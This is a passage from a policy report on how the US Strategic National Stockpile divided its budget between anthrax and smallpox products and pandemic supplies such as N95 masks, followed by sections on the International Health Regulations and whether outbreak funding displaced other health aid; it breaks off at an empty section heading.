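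The cost of replacement depends on what the reserve is for. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe flu pandemic. They suggest buying a fifth of the target each year, because most respirators last about five years. The table applies that method, assuming for illustration that an N95 costs $1 and ignoring storage costs.

| N95s in reserve | Total cost | Cost per year | Share of a $600m budget |
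|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 85 million (sent out in 2009) | $85m | $17m | 3% |
| 1.7 billion (low estimate of need) | $1,700m | $340m | 57% |
| 3.5 billion (high estimate of need) | $3,500m | $700m | 117% |

Under these assumptions, replacing the masks used in 2009 would have been cheap, but they would have met at most 5 per cent of the need in a severe pandemic. They could still have protected hospital staff in the places hit first while factories increased production. A reserve large enough for a whole pandemic would have used more than half of the budget, and critics might have complained that masks were crowding out everything else.

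Officials also had reason to think hospitals could buy masks for themselves. American manufacturers made about 1.5 billion N95s in a normal year, and after an anthrax attack on one city, suppliers could send masks from the rest of the country. Former managers of the stockpile have said they never expected it to supply the whole country with protective equipment for months, according to The Daily Signal's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*.

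In a pandemic, however, every hospital orders at once, and the 2009 backlog had already shown that the market could not keep up. Many N95s, or the materials for them, also came from abroad, where governments might stop exports. The Federation of American Scientists later argued that large fixed reserves of masks work badly and recommended a rotating stock, in which older masks are used and replaced with new ones. This is possible because hospitals use masks every day. The commercial market therefore justifies storing masks differently from vaccines, but it does not justify letting the reserve run down.

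### The anthrax vaccine maker

Many critics blame the spending pattern on Emergent BioSolutions, the only supplier of the stockpile's anthrax vaccine. The company, then called BioPort, bought the rights to the vaccine from the state of Michigan for $25 million in 1998, when the factory was at risk of losing its FDA licence.

The anthrax letters greatly improved BioPort's prospects. Rempfer's critical history *The Anthrax Vaccine* (2022) describes a shift from long-established advice to use the vaccine sparingly to mass purchases for civilians. BioPort encouraged this shift by lobbying Congress for a national vaccination programme and claiming it could supply the entire country, according to Brickley's *National anthrax vaccination urged*. The Washington Examiner's *Costly program with a shady past* reports that the health department later ordered five million civilian doses for $122.7 million,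 or about $25 each.

In March 2021 The New York Times published an investigation based on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. It found that the financial interests of a few biotechnology companies, including Emergent, had largely driven decisions about the stockpile's budget. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021), Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of that budget over the previous decade, while masks and other pandemic supplies repeatedly lost out.

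GAO's figures suggest a smaller but still very large share for the later years. Nearly half of $600 million a year would be about $2 billion over seven years, while GAO counted $1.7 billion from 2015 to 2021 for four anthrax and smallpox products from one manufacturer. GAO did not name the company, but the description fits Emergent, which also sells smallpox vaccine. The Times covered earlier years as well, and may have counted a newer anthrax vaccine or compared the spending with a narrower budget, so the two findings may be consistent.

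The Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) relied heavily on the Times but added details about prices. A dose cost about $3.35 in 1998, $28 by 2010 and more than $30 by 2021. In 2009 the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four, so the government could maintain the same stock by buying a quarter fewer doses a year. Emergent then received about $30 million extra for doses it had already delivered, and a higher price for future ones. Some of the increase since 1998 may reflect the cost of repairing a troubled factory, but the government also had little bargaining power because it had only one supplier.

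The subcommittee also questioned the role of Robert Kadlec. Emergent paid Kadlec's consulting firm $360,000 between 2012 and 2015, and he became head of ASPR in 2017. ASPR took over the stockpile from the CDC in 2018, a change Emergent had encouraged. In 2019 ASPR awarded Emergent a ten-year, $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine and a $261 million order for anthrax vaccine.

Emergent's founder, Fuad El-Hibri, rejected the charge under oath at the hearing recorded in *Examining Emergent BioSolutions' Failure to Protect Public Health and Public Funds* (2021). He said it was "simply not true" that their relationship had influenced contracts, and that career officials had overseen all the contracts under standard procedures. In a statement quoted in WEIS Radio's *Emergent BioSolutions officials facing questions from lawmakers as part of vaccine probe*, a company spokesperson said Emergent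 had performed "many vital missions" for the government.

Kadlec is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the government was already buying large amounts of anthrax vaccine years before his appointment. Lobbying may have had an effect throughout. There is good evidence that the company sought larger orders and charged far more over time, but weaker evidence of how many doses the government would have bought without the lobbying.

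### Products with no other buyer

Stockpile officials gave GAO a different explanation. They had treated anthrax and smallpox as priorities for many years, and approved products were available, while countermeasures for many other threats were still in development. They held some of these products in large quantities and had to keep replacing them as they expired. Anthrax vaccine lasts four years, and a smallpox antiviral pill lasts seven.

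Masks also expire, so expiry does not explain why officials neglected them. HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'* reported that five years after the pandemic, hospitals were shocked at the cost of replacing old respirators. Mask factories can still sell to hospitals if the government stops buying, but anthrax vaccine has almost no other customers, so its only factory may close.

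The 2016 review listed five products that the government should buy partly to keep their factories working, including the four anthrax and smallpox products that later cost $1.7 billion. Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, told Congress that reliable vaccine production often takes years to reach and that stopping it would be a serious mistake. Kramer had an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because a country that discovers an attack cannot wait years for a factory to produce vaccine reliably.

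This justifies buying enough to keep a factory open, but it doesn't show that the government bought the right amount. Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, published an estimate that about 500,000 doses of anthrax vaccine had expired in the stockpile every month since 2008. Its author favoured vaccinating people before an attack, so the figure should be treated with caution. If it is roughly right, and each dose cost about $28, almost $170 million worth of vaccine expired each year. Any reserve will waste some stock, but at that rate even a modest cut in the target would have saved a lot of money.

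The need to maintain existing products also made it hard to add new ones. Officials kept the recommended quantities stable so that companies could plan, and most were the same in the 2021 review as in 2015. About two-thirds of the spending from 2015 to 2021 was on products that BARDA had helped develop, and 77 per cent of that was for anthrax and smallpox. No law required the stockpile to buy these products, but it usually did, so early decisions about which threats to research affected the budget long afterwards.

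### Was the spending a mistake?

Whether the government spent too much depends on the size of each risk and on what the money achieved, as with FEMA's spending on nuclear war. Neither the lobbying nor the lack of other buyers can settle the question, because a company can lobby for a product that the country needs, and officials with no conflict of interest can still buy the wrong things.

The case for stockpiling vaccine is stronger for smallpox than for anthrax. Smallpox spreads from person to person, and most people have no immunity because the last natural case was in 1977. A release could therefore become a pandemic, and vaccine would be essential to stopping it. Anthrax does not spread between people, and early treatment often cures it. An attack on a large city could still kill thousands, but antibiotics would provide much of the protection, so the vaccine's benefit is limited to what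 it adds to them. The Domestic Preparedness article argued that if terrorists used a strain resistant to antibiotics, victims would almost always die before a vaccine given after exposure could protect them. If so, stockpiled vaccine would do little to help the victims of one of the worst forms of attack.

The likelihood of an attack is much less certain. The House subcommittee noted that the director of national intelligence had called the anthrax threat from lone actors "low" in 2012, and that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment had not mentioned anthrax since. That rating did not cover an attack by a government or an organised group. There had been four flu pandemics in the century before 2019, so planners had much better reason to expect another than to expect an attack.

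The government spent about $500 million a year on anthrax and smallpox products. At an assumed price of $1 a mask, it could have maintained a reserve of 85 million N95s for $17 million a year, or about 3 per cent of that amount. Buying the masks would have been better if they would have saved more lives than the least useful 3 per cent of the anthrax and smallpox spending. Critics can make this argument without showing that the government exaggerated the danger of the two diseases.

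Earlier annual reviews had proposed holding less anthrax vaccine, and the 2015 review proposed cutting both vaccine and antibiotics to stay within the budget. The proposals suggest that experts thought anthrax was a reasonable place to save money, although ASPR warned that such trade-offs increased risk. Kadlec later told the Times, "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s."

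Failing to replace even a modest number of masks therefore looks like a mistake and a small case of capture. It is much harder to show that three-quarters was too large a share for anthrax and smallpox, because a smallpox release could have been worse than any flu pandemic of the past century and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability.

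## The stockpile during and after COVID-19, 2020–2026

In December 2019, just before COVID-19 spread, the Strategic National Stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators and 30.8 million surgical masks, according to GAO. Counts of about 12 million and about 30 million "masks" both circulated during the pandemic, probably because the first included only N95s and the second only surgical masks, which protect the wearer less. Officials had acquired most of this equipment in response to the 2009 flu pandemic, so much of it was about ten years old.

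During the pandemic, federal officials set a goal of holding a 90-day supply of critical equipment. The table uses GAO's inventory figures.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal | 2019 stock as share of goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N95 respirators | 12.6m | 626m | 300m | 4% |
| Surgical masks | 30.8m | 412m | 400m | 8% |
| Gloves | 16.9m | 4,300m | 4,500m | 0.4% |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8m | 79m | 265m | 2% |
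| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 | 11% |

At the rate of use these goals imply, the N95s would have lasted less than four days and the gloves about eight hours. Officials set the goals after the pandemic had begun, so it would be unfair to blame earlier planners for missing them. But replacing the 85 million N95s sent out in 2009 would have added about 25 days of supply for perhaps $17 million a year, which strengthens the case that failing to replace them was a mistake.

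### What the relief money bought

In fiscal 2020 and 2021, ASPR committed $10.6 billion in COVID-19 relief funds to the stockpile. About $6.1 billion paid for supplies delivered to the stockpile. Roughly $5.5 billion of that went to ventilators and protective equipment, more than a hundred times what officials had spent on those items in the previous five years. The other $4.5 billion covered transport, warehouses, supplies shipped straight to states, and contract work such as packing kits of needles and syringes for vaccination.

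Much of the equipment came too late for the first months of the pandemic. In October 2020 the stockpile had only 2 million gloves and 1 million gowns, fewer than before the pandemic, and its supply of N95s did not reach the 90-day goal until February 2021. By early 2022 the stockpile had enough N95s for the White House to offer 400 million to the public.

The relief money paid for equipment, but it remained unclear who would pay to keep it. In 2022 ASPR expected to spend about $111 million a year to store and maintain ventilators, equal to 13 per cent of the stockpile's regular budget. In fiscal 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and a third for products kept at very low temperatures. According to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the closures freed almost $38 million that year for other projects.

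In 2025 ASPR also ended two services useful in many kinds of emergency. It ended its Federal Medical Stations, sets of beds and supplies for treating patients outside hospitals, and began offering them to states. It also ended the "12-hour push packages", each with 50 tons of medical supplies ready to send anywhere in the country. Such rapid delivery had been one of the stockpile's original purposes.

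The stockpile's regular budget grew from about $600 million a year before the pandemic to $1 billion in fiscal 2026. But most of the money that ASPR assigns to particular threats still goes to anthrax and smallpox.

### Stated needs and actual purchases

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (July 2026) estimates that four federal health agencies would need $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from fiscal 2025 to 2029. Pandemic flu accounts for 23 per cent of the total, anthrax and smallpox together for 5 per cent, and work not tied to one threat for 34 per cent. That work includes tests that can identify unknown germs and vaccine technology that companies can adapt quickly to a new disease.

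The stockpile's purchases look very different. The table compares them with the five-year need and with fiscal 2025 funding across all four agencies. The funding figures are sums of the separate lines in ASPR's spending tables.

| Purpose | Five-year need | All agencies, 2025 | Stockpile purchases, 2025 | Stockpile request, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Work not tied to one threat | $22,460m | $1,265m | $0 | $0 |
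| Pandemic flu | $15,654m | $637m | $24m | $0 |
| Anthrax and smallpox | $3,660m | $502m | $282m | $216m |

The estimated need for flu is more than four times that for anthrax and smallpox, but in 2025 the stockpile spent almost 12 times as much on anthrax and smallpox as on flu drugs. Across all agencies, flu received somewhat more than anthrax and smallpox, but this is uncertain because ASPR warns that the National Institutes of Health research figures, which make up about half of the flu total, are too high.

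The stockpile's budget was $980 million in fiscal 2025. Of this, $152 million went to operations and $352 million to "sustainment", the upkeep of existing stock, which left $476 million for purchases. Anthrax and smallpox products made up 59 per cent of that amount and flu antivirals 5 per cent. The $750 million request for 2026 would leave $350 million after operations and sustainment, with 62 per cent of that for anthrax and smallpox products.

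These percentages could be misleading because ASPR does not divide sustainment by threat. The share of purchases and sustainment together that went to anthrax and smallpox could be anywhere from 34 per cent, if none of the 2025 sustainment money went to them, to 77 per cent, if all of it did. It would be unwise to compare 59 per cent with the three-quarters that GAO found for 2015 to 2021 and conclude that the balance has improved, both because of this uncertainty and because GAO also counted purchases from other funds.

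No one has granted, or even requested, the money that agencies say they "need." CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a report from a University of Minnesota news service, described the figures as requests, but ASPR had told Congress that they did not replace the president's budget. Agencies estimated their needs for 2027 to 2029 without weighing them against other uses of the money. Under these estimates, funding for BARDA would jump from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. If funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026, the agencies would receive only about half of the $66.9 billion.

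The zero for flu antivirals in 2026 should also be read with caution, because it comes from an administration request that Congress did not follow. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) gives the stockpile $1 billion, a third more than the administration requested, but does not divide the sum by threat. Congress provided a separate $308 million for pandemic flu, mostly for vaccines, drugs and factories rather than the stockpile.

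### Why purchases don't follow priorities

Much of the difference arises because preparing for flu requires different spending from preparing for anthrax and smallpox. Only 4 per cent of the five-year funding need for flu is for the stockpile. Most of the rest would go towards developing better vaccines and drugs and keeping factories ready to make them. A flu vaccine has to match the strain that is spreading, so even if officials store doses against likely strains, as BARDA does for bird flu, they may still need a new vaccine when a pandemic starts. About 71 per cent of the need for anthrax and smallpox is for stockpile purchases, because suitable products already exist. An agency that considered flu the greater danger could therefore still spend more of its stockpile budget on smallpox.

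Project BioShield money still can't be spent on flu, which adds to the imbalance. Once BioShield has bought the first supply of a product, the stockpile is supposed to pay for replacements. ASPR lists 13 products that have moved to the stockpile's budget this way or should by 2029, and none is for flu. It estimates that replacing them would cost $126 million in fiscal 2025 and $947 million in 2029, nearly as much as the whole stockpile budget for 2026.

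As they did before the pandemic, officials give priority to products without a commercial market. Products that hospitals use every day have a market, so this rule favours threat-specific capacity over shared capacity, regardless of the relative risks.

A tight budget makes the imbalance worse. If the stockpile received everything ASPR says it needs for 2027 to 2029, anthrax and smallpox would take about 44 per cent of purchases and flu antivirals 12 per cent. The smaller 2026 request included no flu antivirals. One year without purchases may do little harm, because the Food and Drug Administration sometimes extends expiry dates, but several would shrink the reserve.

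None of this proves capture, since a cost estimate does not measure risk. Flu could need more money simply because better vaccines are expensive to develop. Still, the government's analyses rank new respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities. If officials accept those rankings, they need a better reason for cutting flu drugs to zero than that the government is the only buyer for other products.

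### Moving masks to the states

On March 18, 2025, President Trump signed an order giving states, local governments and individuals a larger role in preparedness. The order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, presents this partly as a way to save taxpayers money. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), adds that policy on critical infrastructure would move from an "all-hazards" to a "risk-informed" approach.

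These approaches are not really alternatives, and in 2006 Congress had told FEMA to follow both.

The order did not itself transfer any duties or costs, according to the National Association of Counties' analysis, *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*. But ASPR responded by launching a programme to help states, tribes and territories build their own medical reserves. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes planning tools, expert advice and help with exercises.

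ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (September 2026) says state reserves should be the first source of commercially available supplies, such as masks and gloves. The federal stockpile should concentrate on specialised products and provide backup when states run out or suppliers cannot keep up. ASPR acknowledged that there was no dedicated federal funding for the state reserves. For fiscal 2027, the administration also proposed ending $240 million in hospital preparedness grants, which Congress had kept in 2026 after a similar proposal.

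If states build these reserves, federal purchases alone will no longer show how prepared the country is for a pandemic. A federal stockpile devoted mostly to anthrax and smallpox could be reasonable if the states held plenty of masks. North Dakota already has a large reserve, and local officials can rotate supplies through nearby hospitals before they expire. But a state that has little money or expects federal help has much less reason to buy.

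Separate reserves are also less flexible. Suppose the country holds 300 million N95s and an epidemic begins in New York. If they were all in a federal stockpile, the federal government could send them all there. If states held them in proportion to population, New York would have about 18 million and would have to ask other states for more while those states worried about their own hospitals. ASPR encourages states to form regional reserves, which would help with a local outbreak but much less in a nationwide epidemic.

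The Trump administration stockpiles some widely useful products federally instead of leaving them all to the states. During the pandemic, ASPR planned to store 25 active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, but it had cancelled the plan by March 2022. The Trump administration revived the idea, and the first part of the reserve opened in December 2025. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $327 million for the programme that runs the reserve and supports domestic medical manufacturing. The reserve could help in many emergencies, including a breakdown in foreign supply, although turning the ingredients into finished medicines takes time.

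### Smallpox vaccine against mpox

In 2022 a natural outbreak of mpox, a less deadly relative of smallpox, spread across the United States. The government sent out smallpox vaccine that it had stockpiled for fear of an attack, because the same vaccine protects against both diseases.

But the supply was too small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The State of U.S. Strategic Stockpiles* cites reports that health officials had known for years that they held too few doses to stop an outbreak. Critics blamed a lack of money. Years of heavy spending on smallpox had not produced enough of the vaccine that mpox required, so how much that spending helped against mpox depended on which smallpox products officials had bought. A pill for treating smallpox, for instance, could not have replaced a vaccine for people who were not yet ill.

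Using the vaccine against mpox also reduced the reserve against smallpox. BARDA is buying a freeze-dried version of Jynneos, one of the smallpox vaccines, partly to replace those doses. It is more stable than the earlier version, which should make a large reserve easier to maintain. ASPR estimates that the stockpile will need $120 million a year for Jynneos from fiscal 2027.

Mpox strengthens the case for stockpiling smallpox vaccine much more than the case for anthrax vaccine, which has no comparable second use. Officials have used anthrax products against natural infections. They treated a patient in Louisiana with antibodies in 2024, and they sent vaccine for people exposed while examining dead cattle in Wyoming that year and in Utah in 2026. A far smaller reserve would have been enough for the few people involved. Antibiotics are the more versatile part of the anthrax supply because some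 also treat plague and tularaemia. Antibiotics accounted for $134 million of the $164 million that the stockpile spent on anthrax products in fiscal 2025.

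## International health rules and outbreak funding, 1951–2026

International health law widened much as the American stockpile's mission did. The International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), at first covered only a short list of diseases. Since a revision in 2005, they have covered any serious health event, whatever its cause. Yet viruses caused all nine international emergencies that WHO has declared under the wider rules.

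The regulations bring governments very little money. Donors decide separately what to spend on outbreaks, and since the 2000s researchers have studied whether funding for the diseases donors fear most reduces funding for others. They have found that it does to some extent, but less than the changes in each disease's share of aid would suggest.

### From six diseases to any event

WHO's member states adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1951, as the International Sanitary Regulations. It covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. By 1981 only the first three remained, partly because vaccination had wiped out smallpox. A government that found a new disease had no duty under the regulations to tell anyone, which became a serious problem when SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002.

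The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, replaced the list of diseases with a general duty to report. It defined disease as any illness that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so illness caused by a chemical leak or a radiation accident can count as well as illness caused by a virus. It also required every country to build basic surveillance, laboratories and response teams, which can be used for any of these hazards.

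Some named diseases kept a special status. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu. Officials must always apply a four-question test to a second group of diseases. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola in this group. Officials also apply the test to any other event that might matter internationally, including chemical and radiological ones. They must notify WHO if they answer yes to at least two of the questions.

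The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 shows how this works. The table's questions come from the official flowchart, as reproduced by Bahrain's Ministry of Health, and the facts come from WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Bundibugyo is one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease.

| Question | Situation on 16 May 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province | Yes |
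| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unusual clusters of deaths in several districts; at least four health workers dead | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, with no apparent link to each other | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Countries often restrict travel out of fear, a response WHO advised against | Probably |

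The first two answers alone would have required the Democratic Republic of the Congo to notify WHO. An international emergency begins only when WHO's director-general declares one, after deciding that an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so on 17 May, before the expert committee that advises on such decisions had met. The committee gave its advice within days, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

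None of the four questions concerns the cause of an event, which is what an all-hazards planner would want, but three of them favour diseases that are unexpected or likely to cross borders. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, yet in a country where it has always been common, officials would usually answer yes only to the first question and so would have nothing to report. These questions are sensible for an alarm, because WHO already knows about malaria, but they would be a poor way to divide a health budget.

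### Nine emergencies, all caused by viruses

WHO has declared these emergencies since the revision:

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
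| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | May 2026 | Still in force |

None of the nine involved cholera, plague or yellow fever, the only diseases governments had to report under the 1981 rules. The wider scope therefore mattered a great deal for infectious disease.

Chemical or radiological events that benefited are much harder to find. WHO did not convene an emergency committee after the Fukushima nuclear meltdown in Japan in 2011 or the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Specialised agencies already dealt with nuclear accidents and chemical weapons, so these events were not necessarily neglected. WHO also did not convene a committee for the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010, even though the epidemic was large and cholera is a listed disease.

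The wider scope may still help before anyone knows what is making people ill. If the duty to report depended on the cause, a government could wait for laboratory results while poisoned food crossed borders. A list of declared emergencies would not show this benefit, and there is little other evidence of its size.

Some campaigners want WHO to use the regulations for slower problems. In 2026 the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health urged WHO to declare climate change an emergency, and scholars have debated whether drug-resistant infections qualify. WHO has declared neither an emergency. The regulations fit such problems poorly because emergency recommendations are temporary and need review every three months. Polio, however, has been an emergency for twelve years.

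The criteria also leave room for judgement about the consequences of a declaration. WHO's committee declined three times to recommend declaring the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo an emergency. In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in a declaration, although the regulations contain no such test. In June, when about 1,400 people had died, it judged the risk of spread abroad low and the risk to Congo's economy high. WHO declared an emergency in July, after a case reached Goma, a city with an international airport.

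### Did money for HIV displace other health aid?

Aid for HIV provides the longest record of what happens when one disease takes a much larger share of health funding. In 2008 the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman compared how much donors committed to four causes between 1992 and 2005: HIV, other infectious diseases, population programmes such as family planning, and health systems. Shiffman relied mainly on donors' reports to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

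HIV's share of these commitments rose from about 5 per cent in 1992–93 to about 30 per cent in 2003–05, according to a commentary from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. But total commitments grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion after adjusting for inflation, so funding for everything except HIV roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Of the three other categories, only population programmes shrank in real terms. Shiffman concluded that HIV funding was probably displacing aid for other health issues, but that the growth in total aid had softened the effect.

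HIV's share of health aid is uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two estimates for 2007, 23 per cent and 47 per cent, from different data sources.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities*, tested for displacement more directly. They looked at dollar amounts because, they argued, malaria programmes lose nothing from a falling share of aid if their funding keeps rising. Their data covered aid payments from 1991 to 2007 to countries with malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and weak health services. They tested whether a country that received more HIV aid then received less for other causes, after allowing for its income, its lasting characteristics and worldwide trends.

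A 1 per cent rise in HIV aid to a country was associated with a 0.09 per cent fall in aid for its health sector. For malaria aid, the working version of the paper gives a fall of 11 per cent a year later, but this is probably a slip for 0.11 per cent. At 11 per cent, a 10 per cent rise in HIV aid would cut a country's malaria aid by about two-thirds. At 0.11 per cent, doubling HIV aid would cut malaria aid by about 7 per cent.

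Lordan and colleagues found no sign that HIV aid displaced tuberculosis aid, perhaps because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, which gives donors a reason to fund both. The effects on malaria and health-sector aid disappeared in countries where no more than 1 per cent of adults had HIV. However, the method controls for worldwide trends, so it would largely miss a decision by donors to favour HIV everywhere at once. The results are therefore a better guide to trade-offs within a country than to the overall effect of the HIV campaign.

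In Rwanda, where about 3 per cent of people had HIV, donors spent $47 million on HIV and only $18 million on malaria, the leading cause of illness and death. A government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources", according to *‘Show me the money’*, a study of US health aid from 1995 to 2019. The same study found that HIV money appeared to be additional overall, because total US health aid rose along with it, but the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell.

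The charge that HIV captured the agenda looks weaker when aid is judged by results than when it is judged by disease burden. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes Roger England's argument in the *British Medical Journal* that aid for HIV was out of proportion to its share of the world's disease burden. But by the end of 2008, more than four million people with HIV in poorer countries had access to treatment, a million more than a year earlier. The charge is therefore stronger for Rwanda, where malaria was the larger problem and received much less, than for HIV aid as a whole.

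### What Ebola and COVID-19 did to other aid

HIV funding grew over many years, whereas Ebola money reached West Africa within months. In *Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid*, Mayhew, Doyle and colleagues (2024) studied whether the Ebola money came at the expense of aid for reproductive, maternal and newborn health in Sierra Leone. They searched donors' reports for Ebola projects and used an existing formula to estimate how much other aid served mothers and babies. The table gives their figures in 2018 dollars, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

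| Aid to Sierra Leone | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total | $484m | $843m | $1,008m | $735m |
| Ebola | $0 | $317m | $384m | $156m |
| Reproductive, maternal and newborn health | $42m | $42m | $42m | $77m |
| Everything except Ebola | $484m | $526m | $624m | $579m |

Most of the Ebola money was therefore additional. Britain was a partial exception. In 2014 it gave $189 million for Ebola and halved its aid for reproductive, maternal and newborn health to $9 million. Other donors made up the difference, and Britain gave far more in 2016.

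Maternal and newborn health still declined. Health workers were unable or unwilling to provide routine care during the epidemic, and patients stayed away from clinics. Estimated maternal deaths rose from 857 per 100,000 live births in 2008 to 1,120 in 2017, the highest rate in the world. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the small changes in aid could not explain the decline. An emergency can take nurses and patients away from ordinary services without reducing their funding, so a study of budgets alone can miss much of the harm.

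Combined figures for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone fit this account. Shimizu, Checchi and Warsame (2022), in *Disparities in Health Financing Allocation among Infectious Diseases*, found that Ebola took 71 per cent of the three countries' health aid in 2015. The remaining 29 per cent came to about $460 million, more than their total health aid in 2012, which was just over $300 million.

COVID-19 brought a much larger surge. According to *Tracking development assistance for health and for COVID-19*, health aid worldwide grew by $14.0 billion in 2020 to $54.8 billion, including $13.7 billion for the COVID-19 response. Total aid for other health purposes stayed at about $41 billion. Within that total, support for health systems rose, while aid fell by 6.8 per cent for reproductive and maternal health, 5.5 per cent for tuberculosis and 2.2 per cent for malaria.

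The pandemic may not have caused all of those cuts. Pitt, Bath and colleagues (2021) found in *Falling aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health* that aid for the reproductive health of non-pregnant women had already fallen by 25 per cent between 2017 and 2019. Aid outside the health budget may also have fallen. *Insights from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of aid from 2011 to 2021, found that after the pandemic began, aid for health rose relative to donors' national income, while humanitarian aid and aid for water and energy fell.

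Donors gave much less for pandemic preparation than for response. In 2020, low-income countries received an average of $14 per person in health aid, of which $4 went to the COVID-19 response and four cents to preparing for future pandemics, according to *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*.

The World Bank has hosted the Pandemic Fund since 2022 to help close this gap. The fund gives poorer countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers so that they can find and contain outbreaks early. Its first round, in 2023, awarded $338 million to projects in 37 countries, a small fraction of the additional $10.5 billion a year that WHO and the World Bank had estimated such countries needed from abroad. The grants paid mainly for capacity that can be used against many diseases, whereas the US stockpile's purchases were mostly for anthrax and smallpox.

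### Whose health security?

Many officials call this work "health security", meaning protection against outbreaks that cross borders. Critics argue that the idea directs money towards diseases that frighten rich countries and away from those that kill people every day in poor ones. They can point to Congo, where measles killed 6,941 people in 2019 and 2020, most of them young children. The Ebola outbreak of 2018–20 killed 2,287, about a third as many, but only Ebola was declared an international emergency.

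One reason, Shimizu and colleagues suggest, is that vaccination has made diseases such as measles a minor threat in many rich countries, so governments there have treated them as ordinary health problems rather than security matters. Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg, who studied delays in the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika, suggested in 2018 that the world acted faster once Americans were infected. Some outbreak money also stayed in rich countries. *A systematic examination of international funding flows* cites reports that US agencies and jurisdictions received between 23 and 36 per cent of Ebola funding.

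These comparisons can mislead because a successful response reduces the deaths used to justify it. Shimizu and colleagues divided health aid for each disease by the years of healthy life lost to it. For Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2017, this came to $603 million per year of healthy life lost. The figure was so high because the epidemic had ended and there was almost no disease left. In the 2018–20 outbreak, Ebola killed about two-thirds of the people it infected, and it could have killed far more if it had spread more widely.

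The comparison with measles is still persuasive, because more money could probably have saved many lives. The vaccine is cheap and effective, and an outbreak of almost 376,000 cases suggests that many children had missed it.

Defenders of health security reply that donors don't have to choose, because the same laboratories and epidemiologists can work on both measles and Ebola. The best-known example comes from Nigeria, where a sick traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, in July 2014. Nigeria had opened an emergency operations centre for polio two years earlier. The health ministry put the centre's deputy manager in charge of the Ebola response and borrowed epidemiologists from the polio programme. Staff made about 18,500 visits to check on almost 900 people who might have caught the disease. Nigeria had only 20 cases and eight deaths, and WHO declared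 the outbreak over in October.

The loan doesn't seem to have harmed the polio campaign. Nigeria's wild polio cases fell from 53 in 2013 to six in 2014. In 2016 officials discovered that the virus had survived in the north-east. An insurgency there had kept health workers out, which is a more likely cause than the three months of work on Ebola.

Nigeria's experience therefore supports the claim that staff hired for one disease can help against another, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Polio was itself an international priority that donors had committed to wiping out, so the example shows one such priority helping another, rather than money for feared outbreaks helping with malaria or measles. Lagos was also somewhat lucky that doctors isolated the first patient in hospital before he could travel further.

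During its much larger outbreak, Sierra Leone needed the same health workers for Ebola and for childbirth, and it did not have enough for both. Shared capacity serves several diseases well when there is some to spare or when the diseases strike at different times. Otherwise, an emergency can take it away from everyday care.

### New rules and less money, 2024–2026

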